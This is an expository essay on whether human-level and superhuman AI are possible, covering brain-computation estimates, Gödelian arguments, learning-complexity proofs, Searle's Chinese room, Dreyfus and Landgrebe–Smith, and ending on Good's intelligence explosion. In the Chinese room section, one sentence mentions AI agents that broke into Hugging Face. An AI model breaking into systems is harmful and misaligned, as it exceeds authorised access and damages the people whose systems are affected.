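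The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, connected by $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses. He thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, partly because the brain doesn't have the energy for much more. So between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses every second. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition. Allowing up to 100 operations for each signal, to cover possible complications, gives a total of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second.

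A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. In a summary published the same week, Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million operations a second per neuron for this, which gives the same range. He guessed that learning and the brain's other forms of signalling wouldn't add much.

He compared this range with the results of other methods:

| Starting point | Operations per second for the whole brain |
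|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| The retina, as modelled by neural networks | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| The visual cortex, compared with image-recognition software | $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Communication within the brain, compared with supercomputers | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
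| The brain's energy supply | At most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ |

The retina and visual cortex figures come from estimating the computation needed to do the work of one part of the visual system, then scaling up. This requires some guesswork. Carlsmith calls his own figures for the share of the visual cortex's capacity used to recognise images "very made-up". The communication estimate comes from the research group AI Impacts, and he didn't check it. The energy limit is based on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ standard operations a second. But a computer might need more than that to match the brain, because the brain may not work by anything like standard operations.

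Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the true minimum could be much lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few you could use. He also warns that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures. He adds that a real computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

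### Thirty years of thinking against one training run

Even in 2020, the largest supercomputers could perform more than $10^{17}$ operations a second. But an AI system has to be trained before it can do anything useful, so it is also worth comparing training with a human lifetime. Thirty years is about $9.5 \times 10^{8}$ seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure, a 30-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of

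$$10^{15} \times 9.5 \times 10^{8} \approx 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train its model Grok 4. That is the largest training run it knows of, and about 500 times the human total. The estimate is rough because, as Epoch AI notes, it relies largely on vague public statements by xAI, but an error of a factor of two or three wouldn't matter much here. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, which is about 20 times the human total.

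If AI systems still can't do some things a 30-year-old can, too little computation is probably not the reason. Even at the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, the brain's lifetime total is about $10^{26}$ operations, less than the Grok 4 training run. The argument would fail if the brain's tasks required $10^{21}$ operations a second, since the total would then be $10^{30}$, about 2,000 times the Grok 4 run, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that they require that much.

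None of this shows that anyone knows the right algorithm. In 2010 Chalmers thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Engineers can now train a program instead of writing it by hand, but they still have to choose what to train, on which data and towards which goal, and more computation doesn't make up for poor choices.

Recent models support this. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reviewers didn't consider Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI probably used more for GPT-5 in total, including experiments, so finding a better method can itself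 take a lot of computation.

The comparison with a human lifetime also leaves out the structure of a newborn's brain, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Engineers have to find a workable structure themselves. If they had to repeat the whole search, Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply that it would take roughly $10^{38}$ to $10^{51}$ operations, which would make computing power an obstacle again. If a simple learning method makes most of that search unnecessary, the total could be closer to $10^{24}$.

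## Mathematical arguments that it could not

Estimates of how much computing power a mind needs assume that some program could do what a mind does, and that engineers could find it. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that no such program exists, and Penrose later took up the argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues allow that one may exist but argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in a reasonable time.

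### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's inference

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such system that can handle simple arithmetic, he constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence".

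Suppose the system proved G. It could then check the proof, and so prove that a proof of G exists. But that is the negation of G, and a consistent system can't prove both. So the system doesn't prove G. Since G is the statement that the system doesn't prove G, G is true. Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, follows from this one.

Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. If we write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, we get a formal system whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce but which a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the person's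 mind.

An obvious response is to give the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom, but this makes it a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. A programmer could also have the machine add each new Gödel sentence automatically, without end. Lucas points out that the enlarged system still follows a finite rule, so Gödel's method produces a sentence that it can't prove either.

Lucas accepted that machines could imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour and outdo people in nearly every respect. He claimed only that for each machine there is something it can't do and a mind can. Even if he was right, this would matter little under most definitions of AGI, because a system could fail on its own Gödel sentence and still outperform every adult in the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose to test.

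He allowed that engineers might one day create a mind. If they built something so complex that nobody could explain its operation in terms of its parts, he would call it a mind that only looked like a machine. So part of the dispute is about the word "machine". But today's computers run on definite rules and count as machines in his sense, so the argument applies to them if it works.

### What the mathematician has to know

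Gödel proved that G is true *if* the system is consistent, so a mathematician who claims that G is true also has to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

Knowing the conditional doesn't distinguish people from machines, because a machine can prove it too. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if some formal system F captured all of a mathematician's reasoning and proved only truths:

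- F can't prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
- F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true".
- F can't prove that F is consistent.

The mathematician, too, could prove the conditional but couldn't establish that F is consistent. This shouldn't surprise her, since F might be as complex as her whole brain. We would expect the same limit if she were a machine.

People have good reason to think that some systems are consistent. Lucas later cited Gerhard Gentzen's proof that elementary arithmetic is consistent as an example of stepping outside a system to judge it. But Gentzen needed principles from outside elementary arithmetic, and their consistency can be questioned too. A computer that has the same principles can also carry out the proof. For his argument to work, Lucas would have to step outside whatever system describes all of his own reasoning, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy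 notes that it isn't clear anyone can do that.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that we may not be able to write down our own Gödel sentence. Writing it down requires a detailed understanding of the system, and the algorithm that a brain runs, if there is one, may be too complex for us to understand. Benacerraf concluded that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does and people can't understand its specification. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence. Even if they could, he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

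Gödel himself concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind far surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

People also have limits like the one Lucas finds in machines. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently say so, but that doesn't mean they have a different kind of mind from his.

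### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had thought about Gödel's theorem well before Lucas did. In a 1947 lecture he said that such theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine could be if it isn't expected to be infallible. In 1950 he added that people also give wrong answers, and that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all machines at once. Lucas has a fair answer to the last point, which is that anyone who says the mind is a machine has to say it is some particular machine, so it is enough to outdo machines one at a time.

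The point about fallibility is harder to answer, because Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because we withdraw a contradiction when we notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

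But a program can follow its rules perfectly and still produce false statements. The computer running a language model may do every multiplication correctly while the model outputs "91 is prime." That error doesn't lead the model to output every other statement as well, because it doesn't derive its answers from axioms. No theorem prevents it from answering yes when asked whether a certain Gödel sentence is true.

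Lucas excludes programs like this by requiring that a machine choose only among steps that can't lead to inconsistency. He also argues that a fallible machine that corrected its mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. This argument would be right if the corrections eventually left a consistent set of statements that some program could list. But a machine can be useful, even brilliant, without reaching that state, and people don't seem to reach it either.

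### Penrose's new argument

Penrose's belief that the brain uses physics no computer can reproduce rests largely on a Gödelian argument. The version in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* uses a theorem of Turing's that is closely related to Gödel's, and it faces many of the same objections as Lucas's argument. He tried to strengthen the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

In that book he argued that if a mathematician were a formal system, she could tell that it was sound (that it proves only truths) by inspecting its axioms and rules, since she would never rely on a rule she thought dubious. Chalmers replies that the system might be a simulation of an entire brain, which has no neat list of axioms. Logicians can construct an equivalent list, but its rules may be about as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could tell that they were valid by looking at them.

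Chalmers was more impressed by another argument in the same chapter, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. A mathematician supposes that F captures all her methods of proof, or "I am F" for short.
2. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, the system we get by adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and that F′ can't prove it.
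4. But she has just worked out that it is true, using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. F′ has exactly these resources, so it should be able to do the same.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers attributes the contradiction to her certainty, in step 2, that she is sound. He shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a computer. Take a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". If she believed H, she would know that she believed it and also believe that she didn't, which would make her inconsistent. She is certain that she is consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But that conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and is inconsistent.

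In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) replied that his argument needs only statements that a particular computation never halts. One such statement is that a computer searching for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will search forever. Gödel sentences can take this form, but H can't, so the contradiction doesn't arise. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts all and only the true statements of this kind and can trust itself without inconsistency. He acknowledges that this reasoner isn't a computer. The example suggests that self-trust can be coherent, but it doesn't show that mathematicians are entitled to trust themselves.

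Someone who thinks that mathematicians are computers can therefore still reject step 2. If the mathematician is F, the argument leads her to the false conclusion that she isn't, so something she was sure of must be wrong, and the obvious candidate is her belief that she is infallible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a historical example of mathematicians' fallibility. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody refuted it until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose says that mathematicians can correct such errors and that he is concerned only with what they consider unassailably true. McDermott thought this reply was too vague to help.

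Logicians have since tried to make the argument precise. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to statements about truth and provability. He built a system with such notions, in which Gödel's either-or conclusion can be proved. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can formalise Penrose's reasoning in a straightforward way. Gödel's theorem gives little reason to think that the mind is not a computer, though that could still be true.

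### A proof about learning

Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation. They argue that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI in practice, without denying that such AI is possible in principle. Their argument therefore bears on the methods question.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can keep drawing examples of how people behave in different situations, with no errors in the data, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. From these examples Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves roughly as people do. The standard for "roughly" is very low. The program $A$ must satisfy

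$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, $s$ is a situation drawn from it, and $n$ is the maximum length of a situation's description. $B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those a person might show in situation $s$. The left side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour in $B_s$. The right side is the probability that a random choice would do so, plus a small margin. If there are 1,000 behaviours and 10 are humanlike in some situation, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, though not exponentially fast. The learning method is allowed to fail on most attempts.

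Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases. Seating plans can be intractable. Suppose a host has to seat 100 guests at two tables, following a list of rules that each name up to three guests, such as "Ann sits at table 1, or Bob at table 2, or Carol at table 1". There are $2^{100}$ possible seatings, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every list of rules, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

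The seating problem belongs to a large family of problems for which a fast method for solving any one would give a fast method for solving them all. A problem is called "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as these. Researchers usually prove that a new problem is hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast method for the new problem would also give a fast method for one already known to be hard.

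The known problem in this case is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples, each a string of bits paired with one extra bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is hard.

Suppose Ingenia had a learning method that worked. We could give it the samples as if the strings were situations and the extra bits were human behaviour. If a perfect program exists, the method will, after enough attempts, find a program that beats a coin toss, and we can confirm this on fresh samples. If no program beats a coin toss, whatever the method finds will fail that check. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is almost certainly impossible, van Rooij and colleagues infer that no such method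 exists.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that such systems are "at best decoys". It also argues that real engineers face an even harder problem than Ingenia, the hypothetical engineer in its proof, because their data is much worse.

### Worst cases and actual cases

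Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the reduction doesn't work because the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes from the distribution of human behaviour in the problem statement to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The bits in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't resemble anything people do, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail on them. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently sampleable distribution, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

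Guerzhoy also points out that the proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people. The same steps would show that a machine can't feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. Neural networks were doing this successfully by 2012. The steps would even apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above a fixed level, which is trivial.

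The seating problem also has easy cases, such as when every rule names only two guests. The host can then seat one guest and follow the consequences. Under the rule "Ann sits at table 1, or Bob at table 2", putting Ann at table 2 forces Bob to sit there too, which may force someone else's place, and so on. If this chain ends without breaking a rule, those guests can keep their seats, and the host moves on to someone unseated. If it breaks a rule, the host tries Ann at table 1, and if that fails too, no seating works. With 100 guests there are at most 200 chains to follow.

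With three guests to a rule, the general seating problem is still NP-hard, because a method that was fast for every such list would also quickly solve every other problem in the family. But the host's own list may still be easy. Guerzhoy makes the same comparison using SAT and 2-SAT, the logic problems on which these seating puzzles are based. He argues that to show human-level AI is out of reach, someone would have to prove that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

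There are signs that human behaviour isn't as patternless as the worst cases. A model of people's chess moves can rule out most conceivable moves because people generally follow the rules, and image-recognition networks use the structure in natural images. Language models are a rough check too. They predict plausible next words far better than chance, even in documents many pages long, which they couldn't do if human writing were that patternless. But writing is only part of what people do, and Guerzhoy himself says that nobody has shown that human behaviour as a whole is feasible to learn.

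According to Guerzhoy, the authors defend their proof by saying that it covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. He answers that these still include many that look nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output.

People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so someone might try to repair the proof by finding behaviour like this in them. But the examples would be easier to learn from if they included the written steps. If they left out something essential, such as a secret encryption key, neither a machine nor another person would be able to predict the result.

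Van Rooij and colleagues also say it is a mistake to assume from the apparent success of current systems that performance will keep improving until it reaches the human level. They argue that their result shows it can't scale up that far. If Guerzhoy is right about the reduction, the theorem gives no reason to expect performance to fall short of that level, though it still may.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

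People also sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems against the idea of a general learning machine. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one version for learning from labelled examples and another for optimisation. In the learning version, every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose four boxes each hold a red or a blue ball, and the first three are opened and hold red balls. If all 16 possible arrangements were equally likely at first, the fourth ball is as likely to be blue as red. A learner that expects the pattern to continue will do no better on average than one that always expects it to break.

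The theorems rule out a method that is best at every conceivable problem. But if every arrangement of the world were equally likely, people would do no better than machines, so the theorems can't show that people have a kind of general intelligence that machines must lack. The real world is full of regularities, and a learner with suitable expectations can use them. Legg and Hutter's formula builds in one such expectation by giving simple environments more weight.

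Inductive biases are a learner's built-in expectations. Guerzhoy notes that the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had biases well suited to images. He accepts that we may never find biases good enough to train an AGI, but nobody has proved that we can't. Newborn children evidently have biases that allow them to learn to behave like people, so suitable ones exist.

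## Arguments from understanding, the body and the complexity of the brain

According to three well-known arguments, no computer program can supply the understanding, the body or the living brain involved when a child learns to behave like a person. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. Hubert Dreyfus, his colleague at Berkeley, argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to model, and therefore to engineer.

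People cite understanding, the body and the complexity of the brain in arguments against human-level AI. It matters whether such an argument shows that a machine can't do everything people do, or only that it would understand nothing or have a mind quite unlike ours, because either of those might be true of a machine that does everything people do.

### The Chinese room

Searle directed his argument at a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could work out that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't include that detail, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that programs like this literally understood the stories, a belief Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection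 to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested strong AI by imagining that he did the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when other symbols come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions. Even if the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

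He later put the argument more generally, in a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they work on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations are not enough by themselves to produce contents.
4. So programs are not enough by themselves to produce minds.

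The story of the room is there to support the third premise.

### The replies

Perhaps the most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain understands English although none of its neurons do. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". He added that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things too, since they can also be described as processing information.

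Memorising the rules may not settle the matter. The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if someone outside wrote, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't give Searle's height or his breakfast, so if they express anyone's beliefs, they express someone else's. Cole and others infer that the running program might amount to a second mind in the same head, in which case Searle couldn't tell us whether that mind understands Chinese.

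Searle thinks this kind of reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in the second mind is its fluent Chinese, and the dispute is about whether fluency is enough for understanding. He is right that fluency doesn't prove understanding. But his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that running the program creates no understanding at all, which is what he set out to show.

According to the robot reply, a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle points out that anyone who says this concedes that shuffling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling papers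 is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that some other link might work, though he didn't know which.

Other critics proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes arranged like the neurons. He found it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle can no longer rely on what he himself would or wouldn't understand, and has only the intuition that water pipes don't think.

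The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave an example of how such intuitions go wrong. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of electromagnetic waves, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. A room full of paper, or of pipes, may likewise be too slow and too simple for us to recognise understanding in it.

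### Performance without understanding

The Chinese room can't show that computers will fall short of people at any task, because Searle assumes that the man following the program answers as well as a native speaker. If a chatbot misreads a story, that is evidence about its abilities, but Searle's argument doesn't predict the mistake and isn't supported by it.

Searle accepted that machines can think, writing that "we are precisely such machines." He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that one made from different chemicals might, just as photosynthesis might work without chlorophyll. But he denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. Even if he was right, an AI system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, or reach any score on Legg and Hutter's formula, without understanding anything. The agents that broke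 into Hugging Face did the same damage whether or not they understood what they were doing.

### A room that runs a language model

Schank's programmers wrote their restaurant script by hand, whereas a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Philosophers such as the Churchlands and Andy Clark thought this kind of difference mattered. They agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but disagreed with him about neural networks, which work more like the brain.

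Searle's reasoning doesn't depend on how the program was made, though. A person could in principle do a language model's arithmetic on paper without knowing what language its words were in. If the model has 100 billion weights and needs about two steps of arithmetic per weight to produce a word, someone doing one step a second would take more than 6,000 years per word.

The example also strengthens the suspicion that the story misleads us. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that takes years to notice a predator isn't clever in any useful sense. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, disagrees, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood English. If understanding doesn't depend on speed, the room's slowness is no reason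 to deny that it understands.

Agents are a little like the robot in the robot reply, because they can act on the world and get feedback. For example, an agent can change a line of code and test whether the program still runs. Searle could give the same answer as before, since the result reaches the model as more symbols. Fodor's response also applies, and nobody has settled which links to the world are the right ones.

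A model's own claims about whether it understands aren't good evidence, because its training shapes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first claimed to understand English, then agreed that it didn't truly understand meaning when the questioner brought up Searle. Passing the Turing test doesn't settle the matter either. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed it and still deny that they are intelligent. If a system used language as well as people do in every situation, no test of its behaviour could reveal whether it "really" understood. Some critics conclude that "really" would then add nothing. Someone who thinks, as Searle came to, that understanding involves consciousness will say the difference is real even if we can't detect it.

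### Dreyfus and know-how

Dreyfus attacked AI before Searle did, and his argument was about what machines could do. He made it in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which he reissued in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that the brain works like a digital computer and that people could turn understanding into explicit rules. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sums up the 1992 argument as saying that computers may know that something is so but will never know how to do things.

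Schank's restaurant script shows why this worried people. Suppose a programmer adds the rule "customers pay before they leave." A customer may leave without paying because the food was inedible, because a friend has already paid or because the kitchen is on fire. The programmer can add these exceptions, but they have their own exceptions, so she needs further rules about when each one applies. Diners don't seem to consult such a list. After years of eating with other people, they can usually tell what to do in a given situation.

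Physical skill is harder still to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, but to teach an apprentice she will probably have to let him feel it too. In Dreyfus's view, her knowledge consists in what her trained body is ready to do, not in facts she has forgotten how to state, and much of our more intellectual competence depends on a similar background that we never spell out.

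People may follow rules without being aware of them, as they seem to do with much of grammar. But that wouldn't have helped the programmers of the 1970s, who could only write down rules that somebody was able to state.

### What survives when machines learn from examples

Engineers no longer have to state the rules, because a neural network learns from examples. This partly supports Dreyfus, since researchers made much of their progress on vision and language after they stopped trying to write the knowledge down. But it also shows that a computer can acquire a skill that nobody can put into words, so the claim that skill can't be captured in explicit rules is no longer an objection to AI in general.

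The computer still follows rules, as a defender of Dreyfus might object, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about restaurants or dough. The baker's neurons also obey the laws of chemistry, and people don't conclude from this that the baker lacks know-how.

His point about the body is harder to assess because it can mean several things. If it means that a machine needs a body to knead dough, it is true, but *Levels of AGI* and some other definitions exclude physical tasks. It can also mean that words have no meaning for a system that has never seen or touched anything. That is close to the idea behind the robot reply, and it concerns understanding more than performance. Or it can mean that a system without a body will fail even at desk work, because reasoning about the world depends on having lived in it. This would limit performance, and the computer scientist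 Yann LeCun makes a related technical case against language models. Only experiments can show whether this prediction is correct.

Even if a body turned out to be necessary, engineers could provide one. Some researchers already teach robots by showing them an object from several angles while telling them its name. Self-driving cars are better evidence against Dreyfus than against Searle's Chinese room argument, which the philosopher Paul Thagard thinks they have refuted. Driving is a good example of know-how, and Searle never denied that a computer could drive. A car has no hunger or fear, and nothing matters to it. Someone who thinks human intelligence grows out of such concerns can reasonably doubt that a machine without them would have a human-like mind, but it doesn't follow that the machine would perform worse than a person. On performance, Dreyfus's argument supports only the conclusion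 that nobody will reach human level by writing out the rules by hand.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim much more, namely that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) has the same core argument and still includes a chapter on why machines won't master human language. Despite the mathematical label, the argument isn't a proof like Gödel's. It runs roughly as follows:

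1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To do that, we need a mathematical model that predicts how they behave.
3. They form a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

By "complex" they mean more than complicated. Simon lists the seven features they have in mind:

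- The system gains and loses parts, and the kinds of parts can change.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- Averaging over the states the system could be in doesn't predict what it will do.
- Outside energy keeps it from settling down.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- Tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

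Planets have only some of these features. NASA can't find exact solutions to the equations for several bodies pulling on each other, but its approximations were good enough to hit an asteroid seven million miles away and change its course. However, nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. Living things have all seven features, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that we will never have an adequate model of a brain. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that getting one would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, which he doesn't expect.

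### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, thinks the argument confuses two kinds of impossibility. No later discovery can get around a proof like Turing's that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) finds no such proof in the book, only statements that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model a complex system. These show only that we don't know how to do it now. To rule out new methods, Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. But hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, and even great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will invent.

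Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs such a model. People drive with a very incomplete picture of the road and sometimes crash, and a self-driving car only has to crash less often. Human abilities vary, so an AI system has to perform within the human range rather than copy one person exactly. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

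Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never required a model to be perfect. They say we can't model, at any level of exactness, how a foraging parrot solves a problem it has never met before without trial and error. The correction is fair, since, as Simon explains, they count a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. But then they have to show that every possible model would have errors that matter for human-level performance. The unpredictability of brains doesn't show that, because a simulation only has to behave as a person might, as in the emulation argument.

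The first premise is the weakest. The engineers who built today's language models had no predictive model of the brain. They know every step of their systems' arithmetic, but they can't reliably predict what the systems will do without running them. Simon makes a similar point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Someone who knows all the rules may still have to run the program to see what pattern will appear. So engineers can build things whose behaviour surprises them, as long as they have some way to select the versions that work.

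If the argument is right about brains, we can't copy a particular person's brain in working detail with the mathematics we have. That would count against uploading a person to a computer, and perhaps against building a closely human-like mind, but it wouldn't limit how well a machine built some other way could perform.

Landgrebe and Smith did make a definite claim about performance in one case. They argued in their first edition that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Rapaport thinks it arguably does respond this way, though he denies that it understands what it is saying. Landgrebe and Smith answer that ChatGPT is still narrow AI, however wide its range, because it can handle only what its training material covers, while general intelligence can deal with new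 situations. Unlike Searle's claim about understanding, their claim about ChatGPT could be refuted by a test, if the testers can find problems that are new to the machine.

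## Whether machine intelligence could go far beyond the human level

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

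Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much the term covers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies it even when people still do almost all the work of building the next system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says the term often means full automation, with no human intervention.

### Chalmers's premises

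Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument that continues from his case for human-level AI:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence, unless something prevents it.

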